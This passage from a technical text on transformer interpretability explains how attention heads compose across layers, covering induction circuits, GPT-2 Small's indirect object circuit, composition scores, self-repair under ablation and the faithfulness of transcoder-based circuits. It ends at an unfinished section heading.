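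QK attributions can account for the distance between one pair of positions by using the W_QK for that distance. The resulting table is correct at that distance but doesn't predict how strongly the same features would match at other distances. A more general description would give the strength of each match as a function of distance, as Bushnaq and colleagues do for pieces of the weights.

ACC++ instead applies the rotation to the residual-stream vectors, but this doesn't remove the effect of distance, because the same feature then appears as a different vector at each position. The method also requires that W_Q and W_K lose no dimensions, which Franco and colleagues checked in the models they studied. Content and distance separate more cleanly in models that rotate only some of the dimensions, where *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the score splits exactly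 into a part that depends on distance and a part that doesn't.

### Choosing the most recent match

QK attributions don't explain how "Sally" would attend to "Aunt" rather than to an earlier title such as "Mr.", and rotation doesn't guarantee that it will. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that when two identical keys are at different distances, which one scores higher depends on the sizes and phases of the rotating pairs as well as on distance.

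Favoring the nearest match also becomes harder as matches accumulate. With two matches, the nearer one needs a score about 2.2 higher to get 90% of the attention they share. With ten older matches, the same lead gives the nearest one only 47%, and it needs a lead of about 4.5 to get 90%.

A head could favor the latest title through the rotation itself, or by matching a feature that earlier layers add to that title. To find out which, researchers could swap the rotations of the two titles' keys while leaving their residual-stream vectors unchanged. If attention moved to the older title, distance would determine which title the head attends to. If attention stayed on the newer title, the head would have to be relying on features that earlier layers wrote there.

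## How heads combine across layers

Heads in the first layer can read only the tokens and their positions. Heads in later layers also read what earlier heads wrote, so an earlier head could, for example, mark the latest title in a text for a later head to find. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. They point out that without it, a two-layer model made only of attention heads would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

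### Three kinds of composition

Let head 1 be in an earlier layer than head 2. At each position p, head 1 adds

   r_p = Σ_j A¹(p, j) W¹_OV x_j

to the residual stream. If nothing else has changed the stream, head 2 reads x_p + r_p, and its attention score (leaving out the scaling) is

   (x_q + r_q)ᵀ W²_QK (x_k + r_k)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, x_qᵀ W²_QK x_k, doesn't involve head 1 at all. Head 1 can affect head 2 in three ways:

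| Name | Term | What head 1 has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | r_qᵀ W²_QK x_k | The query of head 2 |
| K-composition | x_qᵀ W²_QK r_k | A key of head 2 |
| V-composition | W²_OV r_k | A value that head 2 moves |

The remaining term of the score, r_qᵀ W²_QK r_k, involves Q- and K-composition at once. In a larger model, r_q and r_k may come from different heads.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, which allows attention patterns that no first-layer head could produce, while V-composition changes only what information the later head moves.

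### The induction circuit

In the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction depends on K-composition between two heads. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works as follows:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "sat" to "cat" and adds a record to the position of "sat" that the previous token was "cat". It leaves a similar record at every other position.
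2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query from the final "cat". Its QK circuit gives a high score to any position with a record of the same token, so it attends to "sat".
3. Its OV circuit raises the logit of "sat".

The score at "sat" comes from the K-composition term x_catᵀ W²_QK W¹_OV x_cat. For the circuit to work on any token, the matrix W²_QK W¹_OV has to give a high score when both sides are the same token and a low score otherwise. Elhage and colleagues checked this with eigenvalues, which in a random matrix are positive about as often as negative. In the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both this matrix and the OV circuit were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had picked these heads for their large K-composition, but that didn't guarantee the result, because a large product can have eigenvalues of either sign.

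The attention patterns of the two heads don't reveal the circuit. The previous-token head's pattern shows only that it attends one token back, and the induction head's pattern shows that it attends to "sat" but not how it locates that token.

Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. If the residual stream contains each token's position, one head can find the earlier "cat" and fetch its position, and a later head can attend to the position after that. This circuit would use Q-composition, because the fetched position goes into the later head's query. Some models also have heads that match more than one token. Head 5.1 in GPT-2 Small mostly performs induction only after at least two tokens match, so it presumably needs a record of more than the previous token. A high induction score therefore doesn't establish which kind of composition a model uses.

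### How many layers a lookup needs

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer model needs to be exponentially larger than a two-layer model to perform induction. The proof is based on how much information a single layer can pass on.

Suppose a text consists of many pairs of tokens followed by a question mark. The second token in each pair is a 0 or a 1, and the first is a blank, except in one pair, where it is also a question mark. Induction should predict the bit that followed that earlier question mark. Suppose also that Alice knows all the bits and Bob knows where the earlier question mark is. In a one-layer model, the query at the end is the same for every such text. Alice can therefore add up the contributions of all her bits and send Bob only the totals, which for each head are one vector and one sum of exponentiated scores. Bob adds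 the contributions of the other tokens and gets the model's answer. Since Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, her totals must contain enough information to recover any of them.

With a 64-dimensional head that stores each number in 16 bits, Alice can send 65 × 16 = 1,040 bits, so the head can't work for more than 1,040 pairs. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the general result that the size of a one-layer model must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. In a two-layer model, the previous-token head can write a record of the question mark next to the bit, so the later head has to fetch only that bit.

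This bound doesn't rule out induction within one layer of a large model on texts of ordinary length, but it doesn't show that such a layer could perform it either. Under the proof's assumptions, a layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions could send about 66,000 bits, enough for texts of more than 130,000 tokens. Even if one layer could do it, large models may use two heads because that takes far fewer resources.

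Induction can also require matching the last k tokens instead of only one. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an extra assumption, that an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer can't do this for k of 4 or more. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reports that two layers are enough for every k, whereas earlier constructions used three. Both results can hold if the newer construction violates the earlier proof's assumption or uses MLP layers, which that proof left out.

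Some tasks require a model to repeat the lookup. In the sequence "b c a b d a", the first lookup starts from the last "a", goes back to the earlier "a" and returns the next token, "b". The second starts from that "b", goes back to the earlier "b" and returns "c". *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention layer with k heads can't perform k + 1 lookups in a row. The proof encodes k + 1 bits in a text so that the result of the last lookup would show whether the number of ones is odd, which k heads in one layer can't compute.

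Deeper models don't necessarily need an extra layer for each lookup in a chain. If every position first finds its own next step, the following layer can combine pairs of steps into two-step jumps, and the layer after that can combine pairs of those into four-step jumps. These results show what a given depth permits, but a trained model may have learned a different circuit.

### Virtual heads

With V-composition, two heads can act as one. If head 1 moves information from position j to position k, and head 2 moves it from k to q, the pair has its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix:

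   A^virtual = A² A¹,  W_OV^virtual = W²_OV W¹_OV

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads together form a virtual head that attends two tokens back. The researchers often see heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they suggest this may be because virtual heads already do that. A head that finds the previous clause and one that finds a subject could also combine to find the subject of the previous clause.

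GPT-2 Small has 144 heads but 9,504 possible virtual heads, one for each pair of heads in different layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that virtual heads might suit moving small amounts of information, such as whether a text is in the first or third person, for which a whole head is larger than necessary.

To measure how much virtual heads matter, they used a method that removes long chains of heads without multiplying out every chain:

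1. Run the model and record all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with these patterns, saving each head's output but adding zeros to the residual stream instead. The loss now reflects only the direct path from each token to the prediction.
3. Run it again, adding the outputs saved in the previous run and saving the new ones. The loss now includes the effects of single heads.
4. Repeat the third step. Each further run allows chains with one more head.

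Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns of a two-layer model and ran it several times, each time including longer chains of heads. They used the drop in loss from one run to the next to measure how much the longer chains contributed. Virtual heads, which are chains of two or more heads, contributed little. Because the patterns were frozen, this result covers only V-composition. The model was also very small, and they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones.

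### A circuit with many heads

The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 Small, which Kevin Wang and others described in 2022, contains all three kinds of composition. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads such as 3.0 detect that the name has already appeared. Induction heads do so too, using K-composition with previous-token heads.
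2. Inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and carry this information forward, which is V-composition.
3. Their output changes the query of mover heads such as 9.9, which is Q-composition. The mover heads then attend less to the first "John" and more to "Mary".
4. The mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

There are also backup heads, which contribute more when the usual mover heads are missing.

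The original account described a "positional signal" that points to the first "John", the name to avoid, but did not explain what determines that signal. Using SAEs on attention outputs, Kissane and colleagues found that it depends on whether the repeated name came before or after "and". They built altered prompts with different names and extra filler text, keeping only the repeated name's place relative to "and". When they replaced the outputs of the two induction layers at the name's second mention with outputs from these prompts, the model kept about 93% of its preference for the right name. With prompts that changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. The induction heads' attention patterns look much the same in both cases, so mapping the circuit head by head had missed the role of "and".

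### Reading composition from the weights

The indirect object circuit took a great deal of experimentation to find. Researchers would like to find such links directly from the weights, and Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for this purpose. For K-composition it is

   ‖W²_QK W¹_OV‖ / (‖W²_QK‖ ‖W¹_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of W²_QK, and the score for V-composition replaces W²_QK with W²_OV. Even random matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shape. For a residual stream with d dimensions, this baseline is about 1/√d, or 0.036 in GPT-2 Small.

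"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" at first appeared to show that the only large composition scores in its two-layer model were for K-composition between one previous-token head and the induction heads. But the code that calculated the scores had a bug, which was discovered later. It measured how much an induction head's query used the directions in which the previous-token head wrote. This measure is high for induction but filters out most other composition. The corrected scores showed more composition, mainly because two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

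In larger models, two heads can have a real connection but a low score. Suppose two heads in GPT-2 Small each use 64 directions with equal strength. Head 2 reads exactly one of the directions that head 1 writes along, and their other directions don't overlap. The score is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than half the random baseline, even though the shared direction may carry all the information that head 2 uses.

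The score can also be high when nothing passes between the heads. It counts every direction in which the weights overlap, including directions that are never active on the data. If head 1 writes to head 2 only after reading a feature for Chinese text, that overlap counts towards the score even if the data contain no Chinese. The score doesn't include attention patterns, so it can't show whether head 1 writes at a position that head 2 attends to.

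Franco and Crovella found that most earlier heads write something into the query or key directions of any given later head. They also found that the directions that matter depend on the input, whereas the composition score is the same for every input.

### Narrow channels between heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the composition score on known links in GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. It then used SVD to split each head's matrices into rank-one components and scored each one separately. In the example with one shared direction, the shared component would score 0.125, well above the baseline of 0.036.

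This made the links much clearer. One component of inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components when paired with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads showed a similar pattern. Duplicate-token head 3.0 communicated with the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

To check that these channels matter, Merullo and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the right name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the top component of a single inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, except for head 7.3, where it had little effect. Scaling one component up or down could switch head 9.9's attention from one name to the other. Increasing it always pushed attention away from the name in one position, and decreasing it pushed attention away from the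 name in the other, regardless of which answer was right. The channel therefore carries a position, which the mover head uses to find a name.

The limited capacity of a narrow channel may explain some of GPT-2 Small's errors. Merullo and colleagues gave the model a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had it name the missing object. One component could point only to the first or last object, but three together could point to most positions in a short list. With nine or ten objects, the regions for different positions became small and fragmented. Setting the three components to match the correct object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the model's normal accuracy with four.

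No dominant component was found in the K-composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This isn't surprising, because the previous-token signal has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a signal that distinguishes two names needs only one dimension. The method therefore works best when the signal between heads needs few dimensions.

The composition score is also harder to use on most current models because they use rotary position embedding. This makes W_QK vary with the distance between tokens, so there is no single Q- or K-composition score. Merullo and colleagues did not test alternatives.

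### Links on a particular prompt

ACC++, the method of Franco and colleagues, also uses singular directions but looks for links on one prompt at a time. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals that make the head attend where it does, and the earlier components that wrote those signals. It then repeats this for the earlier heads until none are left to trace. The resulting circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, and about eight nodes and seven edges for choosing a gendered pronoun in Gemma-2 (2B).

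These circuits show that the same heads can compose differently on similar prompts. The circuits in GPT-2 Small divide cleanly into two groups by which name comes first, while those in Pythia-160M divide into smaller groups by the prompt's wording.

In the prompt where Jack gives Kelly a basketball, four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to". Head 9.9 then matches the two, combining Q- and K-composition in one attention score. On this prompt, 8.6, an "inhibition" head, therefore draws attention to the right name by supplying a matching feature. When the right name comes first, the query signals that 9.9 receives have a negative cosine similarity with those on the Kelly prompt, and may point in nearly the opposite direction. A fixed score for the pair 8.6 and 9.9 can't show this difference, because the weights are the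 same on both prompts.

The labels for these signals are less certain than the links, and Franco and colleagues describe them as suggestive.

### Composition between features

Chris Olah, in notes that Anthropic published in July 2025, restates the induction circuit in terms of features. If X is a feature of the current token, prev(X) means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X) makes the model produce X. The circuit then consists of three mappings:

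| Part of the circuit | What it does |
|---|---|
| OV circuit of the previous-token head | Turns X into prev(X) |
| QK circuit of the induction head | Matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key |
| OV circuit of the induction head | Turns X into say(X) |

A table of matches between X features and prev(X) features should therefore be close to diagonal, with large values only where the features correspond. This explains why Elhage and colleagues found mostly positive eigenvalues. Olah also expects the QK circuit to match prev(Y) in the query with a feature for "Y was two tokens back" in the key, which would extend the match to a second token.

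X can be a token or something else, such as a sound. When Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes "dream" with "gleam", the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound, which makes it a kind of prev(X). The same scheme covers literal and looser induction. Olah expects these matrices to fit this scheme, but the notes include no measurements of how closely real heads do.

### The same-set suppression head

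The head in Haiku that compares countries with cities shows why composition matters for interpreting a single head. Luger and colleagues first noticed that it attended between places, people and teams. In one text, it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for, so they suspected that it attended between things that don't belong together.

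They wrote sentences to test this. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were in the same country when one was foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

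This fits the geometry described earlier, in which a country's query points away from the keys of its own cities (−0.47) but not from those of other cities (+0.01). Countries and their own cities have a cosine similarity of +0.17 in the residual stream, so the head's query and key weights reverse its sign.

On ordinary text, the pattern was much harder to recognise. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the only other country mentioned, to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Nothing about the word "a" explains this, but in the QK attributions, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature on the query side and a Zambia feature on the key side.

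Luger and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the country. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the capital of Zambia, it was 0.10. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. This supports the idea that the head suppresses matches, but 0.27 is far below 0.87, so a mismatch between countries can't be the only reason "Ivory" attends so strongly to "a".

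They then looked for the source of the Zambia feature on "a". The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked the model's heads by how much they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes the same Zambia features that the suppression head reads. This is K-composition, so the tokens alone could not have explained the suppression head's attention.

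The evidence for the link comes from the earlier head's attention and weights. A more direct test would remove only the Zambia features this head writes at "a" and check whether attention from "Ivory" falls. If attention stayed high, other components would have to be supplying the same features.

Same-set suppression also explains only part of what the head does. The head is active in some passages that don't involve places, and in others that contain places from one region with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues don't think same-set suppression fully explains even the examples about places.

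### Heads in the same layer

Heads in the same layer can't compose with each other, because they all read the residual stream before any of them has written to it. They can still work together, because their outputs add up and a later layer reads the sum.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied the heads that determine when Claude Haiku breaks a line. Character-counting heads in one layer help a head in the next layer measure a line's width. Several heads also contribute jointly to the decision to break a line.

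Heads that each do something simple can represent more when their outputs are added. For example, one head's output might grow with line width up to 40 characters and then stay level, while another's stays at zero up to 40 and then grows. The sum tracks width across the whole range, which neither output does alone. A composition score would miss this because neither head reads the other's output. To find it, researchers have to look at what several heads write at the same position and how a later component uses the sum.

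### Links that nobody has listed

No one has fully inventoried the compositions in any sizeable language model. Merullo and colleagues took a partial step in GPT-2 Small. Starting from one component of inhibition head 7.9, they recovered much of the indirect object circuit without running the model. They then looked for unknown links into head 9.9 and found strong ones from heads 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3.

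The strongest link found from the weights was from head 8.3 to head 9.9. Head 8.3 seems to attend to words that could plausibly come next. In "I see the pork. I am eating", it attends from "eating" to "pork", but much less when the verb is "drinking". Merullo and colleagues expected its output to make head 9.9 attend to the same word. When they added that output to the residual stream, head 9.9's attention to the word rose slightly on average, but inconsistently across texts, so it is still unclear what the model uses the link for.

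An inventory of how heads combine would need data as well as weights. Researchers could run the model on a large sample of ordinary text and measure how much of each later head's attention comes from the output of each earlier head. ACC++ could help because it traces a prompt in a single run, but Franco and colleagues have applied it mainly to a few narrow tasks, and circuits from those tasks don't show how common Q-, K- and V-composition are in general. Learned units such as Lorsa's might give a clearer inventory than whole heads, but researchers would have to check that links between the units also exist in the original model.

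Many connections between heads also pass through MLP layers. If one head's output activates a neuron and a later head reads what the neuron writes, a product of attention matrices can't describe the connection, because the neuron's response isn't linear. ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what caused the layer to write it.

This gap affects even simple recall. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace how Gemma-2 (2B) completes "Fact: capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Hanna and colleagues graphed a similar prompt on the same model, and their graph shows the route running through "Texas" features in the MLP layers, where ACC++ stops. The transcoders Hanna and colleagues used can trace the step from "Dallas" to "Texas", but not why the heads before and after it attend where they do. Kamath and colleagues can trace both the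 step and the reasons for the attention, but have to rely on gradients in the MLP layers.

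## How to test an attention circuit

A circuit traced through heads, features and MLP layers is a hypothesis about how a model reaches its output. To test it, researchers change part of the computation while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

Describing a circuit's parts can't replace this test. In informal notes from May 2026, Anthropic describes two features that are active when a model answers "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and promote words for green. Inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other has no effect. The second feature matters when the question asks for green's hex value, the code web pages use for a color.

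The researchers then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 predict which one in each group would change an answer. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing scored 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most, and 0.355 when also given the tokens each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into.

### What each intervention isolates

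An ablation measures only how much a head matters, and the result depends on what replaces the head's output. Researchers can use zeros or an average. They can also use the head's output on an unrelated text, which is called resample ablation. This keeps the output within the range the model normally produces, but the effect varies with the text, so researchers have to average over many texts.

Patching replaces an activation with its value on a closely matched prompt. Suppose two prompts have the same opening, but one ends "John gave a drink to" and the other "Mary gave a drink to". If patching a head's output from one prompt into the other switches the model's answer, the head carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. Patching can't test anything the prompts share. A head that signals that a name comes next would have the same output on both, so patching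 it would change nothing and the head would look irrelevant.

The direction of patching matters when heads are redundant. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer. Patching one of them with an activation from a misleading prompt doesn't change the answer, because the other still works. But if researchers run the misleading prompt and restore either head's original activation, the right answer returns. If the model needs both heads, patching one with the misleading activation makes the answer wrong, and restoring only one doesn't correct it.

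Steering a feature only inside the QK circuit tests its effect on where a head attends, not on what the head copies. A large change may produce attention scores that never occur on ordinary text. If the model's output stays the same, the feature may still matter, because other heads may have compensated for the change.

Freezing attention patterns during an intervention stops heads from attending elsewhere in response, although their values and the MLP outputs can still change. This helps show what a component contributed to the original computation, but not how the model would behave without it, because the attention patterns would normally change too.

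### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components make up for a part that researchers have removed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it using a head's direct effect, which is what the head's output adds to the correct token's logit without any help from later components:

   self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

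This can mislead researchers. In an invented example, head A adds 3 to the correct logit. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but adds 2 when A is missing.

| Intervention | Fall in the logit |
|---|---|
| Remove A | 1 |
| Remove B | 0 |
| Remove A and freeze B's output | 3 |
| Remove both | 3 |

Removing the heads one at a time would suggest that A matters little and B not at all.

Self-repair also occurs in GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, where researchers first noticed it in 2022. The circuit has three main name-mover heads and eight backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution roughly triples, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57,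 so the backups account for part of the repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They removed whole attention layers while the model recalled facts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing self-repair.

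Rushing and Nanda removed single heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the removal, an effect called self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

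### Known causes of self-repair

One cause is the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, the logit changes by

   (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

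Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect, even though no other component changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat this as a rough indication. The effect depends on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the normalisation divisor shrank in about 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

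Another cause is that later components often partly cancel what earlier ones write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, they found that a single neuron in the last MLP layer often made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of a head near the end of the model. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. Copy suppression has the same result, because head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small has less to suppress when the heads that predict a word are removed.

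Several heads may also be able to do the same job. Rushing and Nanda report that backup name-movers sometimes move names on ordinary text even when nothing has been removed. They suggest that an earlier head normally does the job and signals that it is done, and a later head takes over if the signal is missing. This cause is more speculative than the other two.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation. They think the components that seem to compensate for an ablated part were already counteracting it, and that removing the part only leaves their effect unopposed.

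They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

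   contribution(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core signal weakens. Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 had a reliably positive γ. They chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so these proportions may not hold more widely.

The straight line suggests why a backup can look dormant. With own = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes 0 in the intact model, 1 at λ = 0 and 2 at λ = −1. Its response to the core signal stays the same throughout, even though it appears to switch on when the signal disappears. Intermediate doses can distinguish this linear response from a switch, which would stay off until the signal fell below some level. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at λ = ½ and λ = −½ with a typical error of 9% of each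 component's range.

Different ablations also give different results because they apply different doses. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. Setting it to 4 removes the difference between the two statements, which corresponds to λ = 0. Setting it to zero corresponds to λ = −2, which reverses the signal and exaggerates it by pushing the neuron well past its value on the false statement.

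This is good evidence that some apparent self-repair is a standing response, but it doesn't support a single explanation for all of it. The main experiments cover one task at one token. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three remain unexplained. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they examined. This doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because they replaced the signal with its opposite instead of removing a head, and that replacement need not shorten the residual stream.

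### How many heads it takes to stop induction

Kamath and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested the "Aunt Sally" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from completing the text with "Sally", they had to steer the "name of aunt/uncle" features in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough.

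They suspect a hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. They left a detailed study for future work, so this remains a hypothesis. One test would be to find the heads whose attention to "Sally" rises after steering and freeze only those. If this reduced the number of heads as much as freezing all the others did, the evidence for the hypothesis would be much stronger.

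In smaller models, Rushing and Nanda had the opposite impression, that induction heads didn't seem to be repaired. Neither observation comes from a systematic study of induction, and the two groups measured different things. Rushing and Nanda looked at direct effects on logits, while Kamath and colleagues looked at whether the model still gave the same answer.

If the hydra explanation is right, the larger count overstates how many heads the model normally uses for this prompt. In a model with 1,000 heads, researchers might have to steer 60 to stop induction when the attention patterns are free to change, but only 25 when the patterns are frozen. The other 35 would matter mainly because they could take over when the 25 are steered. But a researcher who steered only those 25 with the patterns free would find that induction still worked, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use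 them.

A claim that a head is necessary is incomplete unless it specifies which other components could change when the head was ablated. A head can be responsible for an answer in the intact model even if the model would give the same answer without it. Conversely, a large ablation effect doesn't prove that the head normally performs the task, because replacing its output with an unusual value can disrupt later components unrelated to that task.

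To find possible backup heads, Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect of ablation increases. In the indirect object circuit, this ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method using only the intact model. The ranking correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method is therefore a good way to find candidates, which researchers should then test by freezing them.

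### Mechanistic faithfulness

An explanation is mechanistically faithful if it describes the steps the model uses to produce its output. Matching the model's outputs is not enough to show this, because two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. Faithfulness matters most when researchers replace part of a model with something easier to read, because the replacement may behave differently from the original on untested inputs.

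*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example where the right answer is known. The original layer takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values, treating each number separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate this layer on random lists, with one list, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), repeated often. The transcoder learned a feature that detects this whole list and outputs it again, though the original layer has no such feature. Training favors this feature because one active feature is sparser than three.

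With convenient constants, the feature could add up the first three numbers, subtract 2, set any negative result to zero, and write the result in all three places. On the inputs below, the feature alone would give:

| First three numbers | Original layer | False feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Removing only one of the three numbers from the original model's input shows that the feature is false, whereas removing all three would seem to confirm it, because the output disappears as predicted.

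One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match the original layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original layer, changing the first input affects only the first output, but the false feature makes it affect all three. Adding this requirement removed the false feature in the toy model. Olah doesn't expect real transcoders to match the Jacobian perfectly, because superposition probably blurs it.

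A single-layer transcoder has to match the model's real activations after one step, which limits how far it can depart from the model's computation. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its early features can write directly to the outputs of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model of Boolean logic to show that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this.

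Suppose a model receives four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d. Its first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer outputs "yes" if both pairs differ. Only four of the 16 possible inputs lead to "yes", so a cross-layer transcoder could learn one early feature for each of those four that writes "yes" directly. The transcoder would be right on all 16 inputs, but its graph would show a lookup table instead of the model's two steps of comparing the pairs and combining the results.

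The evidence from real language models is preliminary. For some behaviours, single-layer and cross-layer transcoders imply sharply different circuits, but this disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

Researchers who use transcoders can check their graphs by intervening on the original model, but this catches errors like the one in the Boolean example only if they choose interventions for which rival explanations predict different results. In that example, erasing the first layer's result before the second layer uses it would make the original model fail, although the transcoder's graph predicts no change. Researchers might not know to try this, because the graph has no node for the missing step. If they changed only the inputs, they would see the predicted output every time.

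These demonstrations concern MLP layers, but the same doubt applies to replacement attention layers such as Lorsa.

### Random and adversarial ablation

A circuit claim also implies that the behaviour survives whichever parts outside the circuit one removes.

If a circuit contains 20 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, there are 2^124, or about 2 × 10^37, ways to keep or remove the other 124, which is too many to check. Researchers can instead sample combinations at random, as an earlier form of parameter decomposition did, or search for the most harmful one, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in VPD.

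Random ablation estimates how well the circuit usually performs, but it can miss a rare failure. Suppose the output breaks only when ten particular heads are missing and ten others are present. A random combination has about a one-in-a-million chance of meeting both conditions, so a thousand samples would almost certainly miss the problem. An adversarial search can move towards such a combination by favouring changes that make the output worse.

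Passing an adversarial test is therefore stronger evidence if the search was thorough. A failure is harder to interpret, because the search may have found a state that no text would produce. A useful report would give both results and the number of search steps, which greatly affected the results in tests of VPD.

A circuit that works alone may not predict how the full model responds when some of the circuit's heads are removed. Gong and colleagues removed the three name-movers from both the full model and a circuit, and compared how much the correct name's lead changed in each. The two changes differed by 0.47 for a circuit without the backup heads, and by 0.24 after they added the eight heads that their method ranked highest. Adding random heads left the difference at about 0.50. Adding heads chosen only for their large effects after the removal reduced it to 0.18, but ablating those heads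 also disrupted unrelated text much more. A circuit can therefore score well on one test because it includes generally important heads.

### The minimum evidence for a circuit claim

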